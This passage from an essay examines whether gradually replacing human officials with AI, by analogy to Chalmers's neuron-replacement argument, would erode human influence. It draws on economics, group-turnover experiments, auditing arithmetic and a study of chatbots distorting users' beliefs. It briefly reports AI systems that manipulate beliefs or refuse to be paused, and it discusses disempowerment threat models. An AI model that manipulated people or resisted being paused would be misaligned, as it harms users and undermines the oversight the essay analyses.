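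The British evidence mostly supports him about the aristocrats' wealth. Around 1850, a few thousand families still owned most of Britain's farmland, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *The British Aristocracy*, and the growing cities needed the food it produced. In *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, Bond and Morton examined records of what hereditary peers left when they died, and found that their wealth began to decline only after the First World War. Duvenaud told Wiblin, with some hesitation, that he had the impression aristocrats ended up slightly poorer, but if so, it took a long time.

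British aristocrats also fared better than some other elites. A LessWrong commenter on an essay about the subject asked about the French royal family and the Qing dynasty. Even in Britain, aristocrats seem to have lost their power before their wealth. The House of Lords lost its veto over most laws in 1911, a few years before the peers' fortunes began to shrink. The war is an obvious alternative explanation, so this sequence doesn't prove that losing power caused the financial losses. But it suggests that a group can stay rich for decades after its position has become insecure.

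Even with better records, the comparison would have another weakness, because aristocrats still had something to offer. Industrialists and workers needed their land, and an aristocrat who lost an estate could become a banker or marry an industrialist's daughter. Ian Turner, replying to Barnett, asked what people could offer AIs that were better than people at almost everything.

### Owning the machines

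Barnett's answer was that people would have property. Retired people live on savings and investments without working, and the law protects them even though the rest of society could easily overpower them. Turner replied that AIs would probably manage capital better than people and might eventually own all of it. He also doubted that people could bind much more intelligent beings with laws. Chimpanzees, he argued, could not have used a law to keep humans out of their forests. That comparison is a little unfair, because people are writing the laws before such beings exist and can try to build AIs that obey those laws.

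Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, develops the point about investment. New technology creates new kinds of wealth, and existing owners rarely capture all of it. The aristocrats could have bought shares in railways and steel mills, but nobody could invest in every workshop that might grow into a large company. Millidge expects AI-run businesses to keep some of the value they create and to reinvest it. Suppose people own everything at first, and in each round of growth a fraction ℓ of their share passes to AIs. If the economy grows by a fraction g each round, then after n rounds

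people's share = (1 − ℓ)ⁿ,

people's wealth = (starting wealth) × [(1 + g)(1 − ℓ)]ⁿ.

With ℓ at 1% and g at 10%, people's share halves after 69 rounds, but they are about 360 times richer. This is the peaceful future Barnett hopes for. Millidge thinks newcomers have historically taken far more than 1%. If ℓ and g are both 50%, people's share falls to about a thousandth after ten rounds, and they lose 94% of their wealth. Whether people end up richer or poorer therefore depends on whether growth outpaces the leak. Millidge thinks people may well live much better than they do now, even as their share approaches zero.

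Growth also can't produce more land. Duvenaud told Wiblin that people might do well for a long time, until they had to compete with machines for something scarce. A family with an acre of land might then seem wasteful to a government that could use the same acre and energy to run millions of digital minds. The family could be hundreds of times richer than today and still not be able to afford the rent, or the tax if they owned the land.

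A reader of Millidge's essay on LessWrong gave what may be the best answer. If AI systems reliably serve their owners, each owner would be like an aristocrat whose loyal industrialists and workers invested as well as their competitors but gave him all the gains. People would then have no reason to fall behind. This would stop much of the leak, at least for people who own capital, but the official on the appeals panel may own little besides her house. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, repeats the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that large fortunes tend to earn higher returns, partly because their owners can hire better managers. So even if humans together kept all the capital, most of them might own very little of it.

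### Living on public money

Governments could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues recommend taxing AI revenue, but warn that this shifts the burden from the economy to the state. People who once relied on employers needing them would instead rely on the government choosing to pay them, while the government also needed them less and less. Duvenaud told Wiblin that people would have to compete for shares of the budget, so each group would have a reason to argue that another group's way of life deserved less.

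Governments also pay people who cannot strike, which weakens this warning. Votes and settled expectations have protected pensions for a long time. But a vote protects people only while the government respects the result, and pensioners have always lived among workers the government depended on. A guaranteed income would be safer if citizens directly owned shares in the AI companies and a court could stop the government from taking those shares. It would be safer still if the government set this up while it still needed its citizens' cooperation.

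### Organized resistance

People will probably object as this happens. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes the account of gradual disempowerment for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, it depicts a society sliding toward catastrophe "without meaningful opposition" and leaves out strikes, protest movements, conflict and changes of mind, any of which could slow or reverse the process.

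Jedlička also argues that people will react to what they expect of AI as well as to what it does. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Workers who expect to lose their jobs may likewise act years before any AI can replace them. He calls such a sudden social break a "social singularity" and thinks it could shape what happens as much as the technology does.

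His criticism is a little too strong. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and that countries which refused to automate would fall behind those that did. But they assume that competition is stronger than resistance without showing it. Duvenaud takes resistance more seriously in his conversation with Wiblin. He suggests that millions of people with free time could become such effective protesters that governments would restrict their freedom.

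Resistance is probably more likely to succeed if it happens early. Suppose a benefits office has 1,000 employees who process 100,000 claims a week. If they all strike for a week, 100,000 claims are delayed and the minister has to negotiate. Once AI processes half of the claims, a strike delays 50,000. Once it processes 95%, a strike delays 5,000, and the ministry may be able to handle those too by adding computing power. People who understand this have a reason to use their leverage before they lose it, which makes Jedlička's early conflict more plausible. But if they wait, the smooth decline that he finds unrealistic becomes more likely.

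### What chatbot conversations can show

None of these predictions is easy to test yet. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined the narrower question of whether conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, distort people's beliefs, values or actions. Two of the study's four authors, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, also wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment, and the other two worked at Anthropic.

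The researchers used Claude models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked mainly for potential harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone did afterward. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a person's view of reality, for example when the chatbot agreed with a user that their family and the intelligence services were conspiring against them. It occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a hundred million conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases.

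Conversations showed signs of having actually distorted someone's beliefs in 0.048% of cases, and their actions in 0.018%. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message written by the chatbot and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me." These figures are probably too low, since many people who regret a message never go back to tell the chatbot. The classification could also be wrong, although its ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time.

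The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with under 1% of those about software. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The problem became more common in ratings data collected over about a year, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot had changed or different people had started giving ratings.

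This is useful evidence about individuals, but it is far from establishing the claim about society. By Sharma and colleagues' definition, even a prisoner can be empowered if they see their situation accurately and act on their own values. The official who lost her seat could therefore count as fully empowered if she understood what had happened to her and wrote an honest, well-argued letter of protest, even though the ministry could safely ignore it.

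The researchers suggest that before AI replaces people outright, people who work with AI may outcompete those who work alone. If an official signs whatever the chatbot drafts, and the ministry rewards her for deciding more appeals, then fewer of the panel's decisions will reflect anyone's own judgment. The study can't show whether this is happening, because it examined single consumer conversations, not work in offices.

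Some measures would bear more directly on the claim about society. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of GDP that comes from AI, the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. A ministry could also find out how much of its work would continue if all its employees stayed home for a week.

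## Checking whether small steps protect anything

In Chalmers's neuron argument, a surgeon replaces one small part at a time and the patient loses nothing, but the slow pace isn't what keeps the patient safe. The argument therefore gives no further reason to relax when a minister promises to automate an appeals panel slowly, by giving an AI one seat this year and keeping the other two officials until everyone has seen how it works out.

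### What the steps are for

Chalmers uses small steps to reach Joe, the half-silicon man, and then argues that nobody could be like Joe. His argument doesn't require anyone to carry out the steps, since each being in the series could be built separately. If his principle is true, a brain converted overnight would have the same experiences as one converted over 20 years. Converting a brain slowly would not make up for chips that don't match the neurons.

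The minister offers the small steps as the protection itself. Spelled out, the reasoning is:

1. When people hold every office, they have real influence over how their society is run.
2. Replacing one more official with an AI never makes a real difference to that influence.
3. So people will still have real influence after AI has replaced the last official.

The argument that people would keep their influence because each handover to AI is small has the same form as the ancient paradox of the heap. A million grains of sand make a heap, and a heap is still a heap if you take one grain away. If you apply that rule 999,999 times, a single grain is a heap. Philosophers agree that this reasoning fails but disagree about where. The argument about AI also works in reverse. If AI held every office and people had no influence, giving one person a job in a ministry wouldn't change much. If you repeat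 that step often enough, you conclude that people have no influence even in a society they run entirely themselves. Because the same reasoning supports both conclusions, it shouldn't reassure or alarm anyone.

Some critics have accused Chalmers of making the same kind of heap argument. He replies that heap arguments depend on ignoring borderline cases, such as a pile of 30 grains that is neither clearly a heap nor clearly not one. His own argument allows for such cases, and he gives a separate reason to think no one could be in Joe's condition.

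The minister has no separate reason of this kind, so the second step has to be exactly true every time. Suppose it is very slightly false, and each of 1,000 replacements removes 0.1% of whatever influence people still have. The share left at the end is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Each replacement reduces people's influence by at most a thousandth of what it was the day before. After 100 replacements they still have 90% of their original influence, after 693 they have half, and at the end they have about 37%.

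The steps also needn't have equal effects. Chalmers can dismiss a sudden disappearance of experience because no known fundamental law has such jumps, but societies have them built into their rules. One extra vote can change a government, and on the appeals panel the second copy of the AI raised the error rate after the first had lowered it. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) cites a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues in which a committed minority could overturn a group's convention once it made up between 21% and 25% of the group. In a group of 100, 20 committed newcomers might therefore change nothing and five more might change the convention for everybody, so seeing the first 20 arrive without incident would provide very little evidence about the effect of the next five.

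### Falling asleep

Chalmers accepts that experience often fades in everyday life, as when someone falls asleep. He suggests that it also fades as one moves back along the evolutionary line from people to trilobites, and that a dog's experience of color is poorer than a person's. He finds none of this absurd, because in each case "the fading is accompanied by a corresponding change in functioning."

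Joe is hard to believe in only because his functioning stays the same while his experience fades. If both faded, he would be like someone getting sleepy. A person who dozes off during a basketball game loses track of the score, leaves questions unanswered, and doesn't insist that the uniforms look as bright as ever. Similarly, a dog with poorer color experience is worse at telling colors apart.

The fading argument can reassure anyone about a handover only if there is an absurd case to reject, and none comes up when the handover changes the organization. The panel starts treating rare cases differently, its members stop dissenting, and the minister can no longer keep up with it. People's influence could shrink a little with each of these changes, and every stage would be as easy to believe in as a drowsy spectator. A sudden loss would be believable too, as the example of voting shows. So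 both outcomes that Chalmers tries to rule out for a brain remain possible for a society.

This does not mean that a loss will happen. An AI that explained benefits law to appellants for free might give them more influence. The neuron argument has no bearing on whether people lose or gain influence, so one has to look at what happens to real groups as their members change.

### Groups that replaced all their members

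The best argument for small steps is that every society replaces nearly all its members within a century, a few at a time, and many have kept their languages and laws for much longer. Psychologists have studied the same process in the laboratory by replacing the members of small groups one by one.

Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell published the pioneering experiment in 1961. They used a visual illusion in which a still point of light in a dark room seems to drift. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* (2014) describes one version, in which one real participant sat with two confederates working for the experimenters, who called out exaggerated estimates of how far the light moved. The participant came to report large distances too. New participants then replaced the group's members one at a time, starting with the confederates, until nobody from the original group was left.

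Participants who had never met a confederate still reported too much movement. But the exaggeration shrank as more newcomers arrived, and about four or five replacements after the last confederate had left, estimates tended to return to those of people who had never heard the exaggerated ones. So the norm survived a complete change of membership, then disappeared through further changes that were just as small. Newcomers could go by what the others said or by what they saw, and what they saw always pulled their estimates down.

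Karl Weick and David Gilfillan asked in 1971 which arbitrary traditions last. In their experiment, the members of each group chose numbers without talking and tried to make them add up to a target. The first players learned either an easy strategy or a hard one, and both worked. Later players soon abandoned the hard strategy but kept the easy one. An arbitrary tradition can apparently survive a lot of turnover if nothing easier does the same job. The appeals panel's hearings may have an easier substitute, since reading a file takes less effort than listening to the man with the back injury for an hour.

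Institutions can make a tradition more durable. In 1977 Lynne Zucker repeated the experiment with the point of light but asked some participants to think of the group as an office, where people retire and others join while the office stays the same. These groups passed on the exaggerated estimates more faithfully. A mathematical model in *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* (2024) suggests that when a tradition is a matter of degree, as an estimated distance is, conformity alone can't keep it stable, but it can last if members reinforce it in one another. On the panel, reinforcement might mean that two officials object whenever the third wants to skip a hearing.

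Money also matters. In *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties including traditions of rule giving*, Baum, Richerson and colleagues (2004) had 278 students solve anagrams in groups of four. Every 12 minutes a new member replaced the longest-serving one, for 10 to 15 generations. For each anagram, the group had to agree on a red card or a blue one. Red paid each member 10 cents, and blue paid 25 cents but was followed by a time-out of one, two or three minutes, depending on the session.

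An anagram took about a minute to solve, so red paid about 10 cents a minute. Blue paid 12.5 cents a minute with the shortest time-out, 8.3 with the middle one and 6.25 with the longest. With the longest time-out, all six groups strongly preferred red by the fourth generation. With the middle one, groups mostly preferred red, but two of them later shifted heavily to blue. With the shortest, groups' preference for blue was weak and unstable. Members explained the choice to newcomers, and some of their explanations were wrong, which Baum and colleagues classified as "mythology." Even so, the traditions tended toward whichever choice earned the group more.

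These experiments were small and used trivial tasks, and solving anagrams for an afternoon is very different from governing for a century. But they suggest why ordinary turnover is a poor guide to a handover to AI. When newcomers don't find a tradition easy or profitable, and nobody insists on it, the group drifts toward what the newcomers would have done anyway. In ordinary turnover the newcomers are human, so the drift is toward things that matter to people. A new official on the panel has a body that can be hurt and a mother who may need a benefit one day, just as the last official did. A handover to AI can move society toward something else, even if it happens as slowly as ordinary turnover.

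### When some of the newcomers are AI

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied what that something else might be, using a game in which everyone in a group saw the same tangram, an ambiguous figure made of simple geometric pieces. In each of 40 rounds, the researchers paired the players at random. Each player wrote a description of the figure, then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. Some groups had only people, and in others AI agents made up between an eighth and three quarters of the players.

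| Share of AI agents | Similarity of final descriptions | Who moved further toward the other side's wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.695 | |
| 12.5% | About 0.75 | Agents, though the difference could be chance |
| 33.3% | 0.534 | People |
| 50% | About 0.59 | People |
| 75% | 0.725 | People |

A few agents helped the people to agree. A larger number disrupted the group, because neither side fully adapted to the other. When agents were a large majority, the group agreed again, but on the agents' wording. Groups with few agents described the shape with words such as "rabbit" and "sit," while groups with many used words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical." The share of descriptions that compared the shape to a living thing or an object fell from 80% to 5%. People were reluctant at first to copy a partner they took to be an AI, but they did so more as the agents' wording became the group's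 norm.

The agents had this effect partly because they began with similar descriptions, which Chen and colleagues attribute to shared training, and partly because they changed their wording less than people did. The agents' training pulled groups toward geometric descriptions, whereas in Jacobs and Campbell's dark room, what the newcomers saw had pulled each group back toward ordinary human estimates.

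The effect varies with the agents' instructions and the model. Agents told to take up more of their partners' wording had less influence on the ideas behind the final descriptions, though agreement didn't change significantly. A weaker model also had less influence. The main model was fairly small and is now old, so current systems might dominate a group more, or they might fit in better. The 12.5% condition had only three agents.

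The researchers also compared separate groups whose membership never changed. An experiment closer to a handover would start with eight people who had already settled on "rabbit" and replace one of them with an agent every few rounds. Such a group might keep "rabbit" for quite a while, as the participants in the dark room kept the exaggerated distances after the confederates had left.

Measuring only how well the groups agreed would have shown little difference between those with 12.5% agents and those with 75%. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) raises a similar problem for groups made up only of AI agents. If every agent contributes generously to a common fund, the agents may be imitating one another, acting on shared expectations, or hoping for favors. The behavior looks the same in each case, but it may not hold up equally well when the membership changes.

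### Whether anyone would notice

Small steps do have one real advantage, which is that they give people time to notice a problem and correct it. Take the 1,000 replacements again, each of which removes 0.1% of people's remaining influence. This time, people win back a tenth of everything they have lost so far after each replacement. If r is the share of their original influence that they have, then

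rₙ₊₁ = 0.999rₙ + 0.1(1 − 0.999rₙ),

and r never falls below about 99%. If they win back only a thousandth of their losses each time, r falls toward 50%. Going slowly therefore helps a great deal if people keep correcting the losses, and much less if they don't.

Unlike Joe, a society in a handover could notice that something was wrong, because its behavior changes. Appellants stop getting hearings, for example, and the panel's decisions no longer include dissents. But journalists, statisticians and auditors have to find and report these changes before anyone can organize against them, and AI may be taking over their jobs too. Kulveit and colleagues think AI decisions may become too complex for people to review without more AI. They also point out that a handover could bring growth, less crime and better public services, any of which might distract people from their loss of influence.

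Savings can hide a loss of skill in the same way, a problem that *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) calls capability masking. The ministry sees the lower salary bill in the first year, but it may take ten years to find out that nobody on its staff can still tell a sound appeal decision from a well-written bad one.

AI could also improve auditing. A human auditor might read one decision in 50, while an AI auditor could read them all and compare the outcomes for people with similar injuries. The AI auditor would be least useful for catching mistakes that it shared with the AI on the panel.

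An auditor also needs to compare the panel's latest decisions with those from before the first update, because checking each update separately can miss a gradual change. Suppose the panel allows 40% of appeals, and each yearly update to its AI lowers that figure by half a percentage point. If the auditor compares 1,000 decisions from before an update with 1,000 from after it, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 2.2 points, so the auditor is unlikely to detect the half-point drop. After 20 updates, the panel allows only 30% of appeals. The auditor would almost certainly notice this if they compared the latest 1,000 decisions with the first 1,000, because the ten-point drop is almost five times the typical chance difference.

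This works only if somebody keeps the first batch. Appeals in 20 years may also differ from today's, so the ministry would do better to keep the original files and have every new version of the AI decide those appeals again. Even that test would slowly go out of date as the law changed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests a similar approach for armed forces. It proposes methods similar to time-series forecasting or following the same systems over many years, because human control may decline too subtly for anyone to detect before people have given up their authority.

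### Measuring human influence

A falling success rate doesn't prove that people have lost influence, since voters may have wanted stricter rules. Finding out would require measuring influence itself. Besides their economic measures, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much widely read or watched material is made mainly by people, how complex laws are, and how well democratic procedures still affect outcomes. They admit that there is often no outside standard to measure against. Legal complexity is also an ambiguous sign, because a long law that an AI can explain clearly to anyone may leave citizens better informed than a short one that only lawyers understand.

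*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) measures human influence with a single score from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). As the paper acknowledges, one number can't show who has the influence or which decisions people can still contest. Its definition of permanent disempowerment is more useful. It requires that people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. People often delegate decisions without being disempowered, because they can change the instructions or take the job back. A minister who can legally dismiss the panel's AI but has no trained officials to replace it has lost most of the influence, despite keeping the authority.

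Another proposal is to give AI systems the goal of increasing human power. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) explores this and lists some possible side effects, including AI systems that manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse to be paused. The paper doesn't examine people's ability to affect how much power others have, which is a serious gap for public offices. An official who votes on the appeals panel has a large effect on the appellant's prospects and little effect on her own.

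A ministry could start with the most direct test of influence, which is to choose differently and watch what happens. Parliament could change the rule on old doctors' letters and see how soon the panel's decisions changed, and whether they changed as intended. Once a year, the ministry could also switch the AI off for a week and have people handle the appeals. They would be slower, and some of their decisions would probably be worse. But if they couldn't decide the appeals at all, the ministry would learn this while some of the retired officials were still alive to train new ones.

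## What remains of the argument when the organization changes

By now the appeals panel has failed most of the conditions for the argument to carry over. Someone persuaded by the neuron argument might reply that no society could meet such strict conditions, and that the argument should still have some force when a society comes close.

### The argument without its premise

Applied to a society, the argument has four steps.

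1. Something worth keeping about the society, P, depends only on the society's functional organization.
2. Each replacement of a person by an AI leaves that organization unchanged.
3. So the organization is the same after the last replacement as it was before the first.
4. So the society still has P.

Step 2 is the same-organization premise. If O(Sᵢ) is the organization after i replacements, the premise gives

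O(S₀) = O(S₁) = … = O(Sₙ),

and it makes no difference whether n is three or three million, because equality carries along a chain of any length.

In a real handover, people can usually promise at most that each replacement leaves the job titles and written rules unchanged. The titles and rules are then the same at the end, but step 4 no longer follows, because step 1 ties P to the organization, not to its written rules. For example, a panel of three officials can have the same written rules as a panel of one official and two copies of an AI, but on the second panel the official's vote can never change a decision, because the two copies vote the same way and form a majority.

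One could repair the argument for the few cases where P depends only on titles and written rules, such as the panel's legal authority to restart a payment. The repair doesn't cover how often the panel is right, or whether an appellant who loses can quote a dissent in court, because these depend on more than titles and rules.

Another repair is to say in step 2 that each replacement leaves the organization *nearly* unchanged. But near-sameness doesn't carry along a chain. If each replacement moves the organization by at most ε, on some measure of distance d, all that follows is

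d(O(S₀), O(Sₙ)) ≤ nε.

After 1,000 replacements, the society could be 1,000 times as far from where it started as it was after one.

### What the occupants are made of

Without the premise, the argument still supports a weaker claim, that being made of silicon doesn't by itself disqualify anything from a role. This is easy to accept for the panel's daily work. Chalmers holds that an element's composition matters only insofar as it determines what the element does in the system, and a vote to allow the appeal restarts the man's disability payments whether a person or an AI casts it.

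The claim is harder to defend if the occupants are supposed to have experiences, for example because someone hopes that AI welfare will make up for lost human welfare. It is then only as strong as the original neuron argument, which biological naturalists dispute because they think consciousness depends on features of living things that ordinary computers lack.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that one can't separate what a brain does from what it is. He cites work by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels which suggests that some neurons fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their own metabolism. A chip has no such by-products, so it would not need to fire for this reason. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth concludes that the replacement argument "fails at its first hurdle." A defender could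 answer that the chip needs only to calculate when the neuron would have fired. Seth grants that such examples don't prove silicon unsuitable, but they make it much harder to assume that a chip could replace a neuron perfectly.

Seth also has a positive reason for linking consciousness to life. He thinks a brain's most basic function is to keep its body alive, and that moods and emotions are the brain's estimates of how the body is doing. Keeping the body alive involves regulation down to the metabolism of each cell. In his view, a computer that simulated all of this would not feel anything, just as a simulated stomach does not digest food. Chalmers agrees about the stomach, but he argues that a well-designed simulation of a brain has the brain's causal organization, and therefore has every property that depends only on that organization. They disagree about whether consciousness is one of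 those properties.

Chips might also leave out the brain's slower electrical rhythms, which Godfrey-Smith (2026) emphasizes in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*. Unlike the firing of one neuron at another, these rhythms spread across large regions as charged particles move back and forth through cell membranes. They change with sleep, anesthesia and attention, in people and also in flies, bees and octopuses. In one experiment, researchers used a fly's reward circuit to turn its attention to an object it would normally have found less interesting, and its rhythms changed. Godfrey-Smith admits that the rhythms could be a by-product, like the hum of an old computer. If they do matter, a present-day computer could still lack what matters, because it could calculate the rhythms without having any.

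He adds that biological naturalists think brains and computers do different things. They don't think two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, and still differ in whether they are conscious. Their view, like Cao's doubts about chips, is compatible with Chalmers's principle.

In January 2026 Ned Block told the physicist Sean Carroll that an abacus and an electronic calculator can do the same sum by different mechanisms, and that consciousness may depend on the mechanism as well as the computation. The material might not matter, since neurons made of other chemicals could perhaps work in a similar way. If consciousness does depend on the mechanism, an AI could compute everything that a person's brain computes and feel nothing. Chalmers's principle would then be false, unless one describes the organization finely enough to include the mechanism. Block gives each possibility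 a 50% probability. A keynote abstract for ESPP (2026), a philosophy and psychology conference, rejects his contrast between roles and what fills them, on the ground that the two are inseparable in living, conscious beings.

Schwitzgebel gives the best defense of silicon in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* Suppose frogs are conscious. A biological naturalist might say that no ordinary computer could do everything a frog does. But computers keep improving, so the naturalist has to name the missing ability and show why computers can't acquire it. Or the naturalist might say that a computer could match the frog in all its main abilities and still feel nothing. But it would be odd if consciousness made no difference to any of those abilities.

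In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* (2026), Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober also restate Schwitzgebel's "Copernican" argument as three premises: the universe contains at least a thousand species with sophisticated behavior, these species are made of substantially different things, and some of the differently made ones are conscious. Like the original argument, this version still leaves doubt about whether silicon systems could be conscious. Kleiner raises a different objection to Seth in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, arguing that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems.

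Seth says he has no knockdown argument and calls biological naturalism a minority view. But functionalism is also a minority view, accepted by only about a third of respondents to a 2020 survey of philosophers, according to Meditations on Digital Minds' *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*. The claim about material is therefore safe when applied to the panel's work, but it remains unsettled whether it also holds for the members' experience.

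The biological views also suggest a problem with replacing officials that has nothing to do with consciousness. The neurons that Chintaluri and Vogels studied fire for their own upkeep, but their neighbors still receive the signals. Similarly, an official goes to the canteen because she has to eat, and there a colleague tells her that the local hospital's standard letter no longer says how long a patient can sit. That afternoon she asks the man with the back injury about sitting. An AI doesn't eat, and its job description wouldn't include lunch, so it could miss what she learned there.

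### Nearly the same organization

Even if the AI closely matches the official, small differences between them could grow over time and change the panel's results.

Control engineers have a precise version of this question, because they often want to replace a complicated system with a simpler model. Pola, Girard and Tabuada (2007), in *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems*, call two systems approximately equivalent, with precision ε, if their states can be paired so that the outputs of paired states never differ by more than ε, and any move by one system can be matched by a move of the other that leads to another pair. Matching moves therefore keep the outputs within ε however long the systems run.

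They prove that such a model exists, for any ε above zero, if the original system is stable in the following sense. Start the system in two different states, a and b, and give it the same inputs u both times. If X is the state at time t, then

‖X(t; a, u) − X(t; b, u)‖ ≤ β(‖a − b‖, t),

where β shrinks toward zero as time passes. Two cups of coffee in the same kitchen behave like this. One may start hotter, but both end up at the temperature of the room.

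A simplified calculation shows why this matters for a handover. Let gₙ be the gap between the old panel's results and the new panel's after n years. If a fraction c of any gap survives to the next year, and the AI adds a new error e each year, then

gₙ₊₁ = c·gₙ + e.

In the panel example, each yearly update lowers the share of appeals the panel allows by half a percentage point. If a court undoes half of the existing drift each year, c is 0.5 and the gap never reaches one point. If nobody corrects the panel, c is 1 and the gap is ten points after 20 years. The drift could also cause more drift, because doctors who see their patients lose might stop writing detailed letters, and then more patients would lose. If this raises c to 1.1, the gap after 20 years is almost 29 points, and a panel that used to allow 40% of appeals allows about 11%.

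In some systems, a small difference can have a large effect without needing time to grow. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes a crowd of 100 people who might riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 starts, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, but just one person riots.

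The same arithmetic applies to 100 officials deciding whether to refuse an unlawful instruction. If an AI that waits for two refusals replaces the official who would have refused after one, the first official refuses alone. Yet 99 of the staff would be the same as before, and the AI would be nearly identical to the official it replaced.

Near-sameness is good enough where something corrects errors, such as a court that keeps to the old standard, but not in elections, bank runs or strikes, where one more person can change what everybody else does. A society contains both kinds of process, so anyone who relies on near-sameness has to say which kind a given office is part of. The answer can also change during the handover. If the court adopts the same AI as the panel, it may stop correcting the panel's drift from the old standard.

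### Writing down what to keep

The ministry could also choose which functions to keep instead of trying to preserve everything. This is the most practical of the weaker claims, and Chalmers's account of when a physical system carries out a computation is a useful guide.

He accepts that one system carries out many computations at once. The computer on his desk, for example, was running a text editor and a clock, and which of these matters depends on who is asking. But whether it runs a given program is an objective question. Likewise, appellants, ministers and judges might choose different descriptions of the panel, but once they agree on one, whether the AI panel fits it is a matter of fact.

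Chalmers also prefers descriptions that divide a system into parts, because far fewer systems can satisfy them than can satisfy descriptions that give the whole state a single label. If the ministry specifies only the panel's inputs and outputs, a single AI that prints three votes and an occasional dissent could pass. A better specification requires three distinct members, each able to reach a different conclusion from the same file. It might look like this, with invented numbers.

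| What to keep | Requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The majority is wrong on at most 3% of appeals | Judges decide a random sample again without seeing the panel's decisions |
| Independent judgment | When one member is wrong, a given colleague is wrong too less than 30% of the time | Record each vote before the discussion and compare it with the judges' answer |
| Sound handling of rare cases | The panel hears the late appeal from the man who was in a coma, refuses unlawful instructions and reports them to a court | Mix invented appeals and instructions with real ones |
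| A real hearing | What the appellant says can change the result | Run the same hearing again with one important answer changed |
| Human control | When parliament changes a rule, decisions change within a month | Change a minor rule and count |
| Reasonable speed | Nobody waits more than eight weeks | Triple the number of appeals for a while |

Unlike the surgeon, the ministry can also list differences it would welcome, such as fewer mistakes in the last file of the afternoon.

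A specification protects only what somebody thought to write down. The official's lunch isn't in the table, and the ministry might deliberately leave out the refusals because they are inconvenient. Letting appellants and judges write part of the specification would help, as would having retired officials watch the trial for anything missing, though they would probably still overlook something.

### Trying several replacements at once

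Even a good specification can mislead the ministry if it tests each role separately. Suppose 10,000 people who deserve the benefit appeal to the panel, and everyone who loses goes on to a higher tribunal. When three people sit on each body, the panel and the tribunal each wrongly dismiss 2.8% of these cases, and their errors are independent. An AI wrongly dismisses 5%, and if both bodies use it, it makes the same mistakes twice. The table shows how many deserving people lose at both stages.

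| | Human tribunal | AI tribunal |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 8 | 14 |
| AI panel | 14 | 500 |

If the ministry tests an AI panel under a human tribunal, it finds six more people who lose twice. It also finds six more if it tests an AI tribunal above a human panel. Adding these effects, it would expect 20 people to lose twice after both replacements, but the actual number would be 500.

The ministry can avoid this by assigning districts at random to the four arrangements. The trial wouldn't have to be large. With 200 deserving appellants in each arrangement, about ten would lose twice where both bodies are AI, and probably none would in the other three. Judges would have to review the cases to find out who deserved to win, and the ministry should pay anyone the judges found had been wrongly turned down.

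Each additional role doubles the number of arrangements. Adding the office that makes the first decision on a claim gives eight, and ten roles give 1,024, which is too many to test. But the ministry could group roles that use the same model or pass work to one another, and always include an arrangement with every role replaced. The trial should run for a year or more, so that backlogs and shared habits have time to develop, and end by handing the work back to people to check that they can still do it.

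The most serious objection is that any such trial takes place in a society that still runs on human work. The officials who lose their seats can look for jobs elsewhere. Other people's wages still pay for the benefits, and the minister still has to worry about a strike by bus drivers. None of this would be true at the end of a full handover, and a country that replaced everyone at once would have no other districts to compare with. A trial can give good evidence about a panel and a tribunal, but much less about handing over most of the roles that steer a society.

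### What the comparison is still good for

The neuron analogy can also suggest where to look for problems. If an AI replaced an official on the appeals panel, someone who has the surgery in mind would ask which people and offices used to depend on the official, and whether they can depend on the AI in the same way. That question brings up the tribunal that uses the same model, the taxes nobody pays any longer, and the news from the canteen. A debate that began with whether a machine can understand pain, as it easily might, could miss them.

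A skeptic can fairly object that a good auditor would draw the same map of who depends on whom without a thought experiment about brains. Another drawback is that the analogy encourages people to think of officials as mere parts. It is still a useful reminder of how much would have to stay the same for an organization to be unchanged, as long as we also ask what happened to the people who left.

### Institutions that improve by changing

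Human institutions reorganize all the time, often for the better. Before 1872, British voters announced their choices in public, so a landlord could evict tenants who had voted against his candidate. The secret ballot changed this organization by cutting the link between a tenant's vote and what the landlord knew. This made tenants better off, so breaking such links is not bad in itself.

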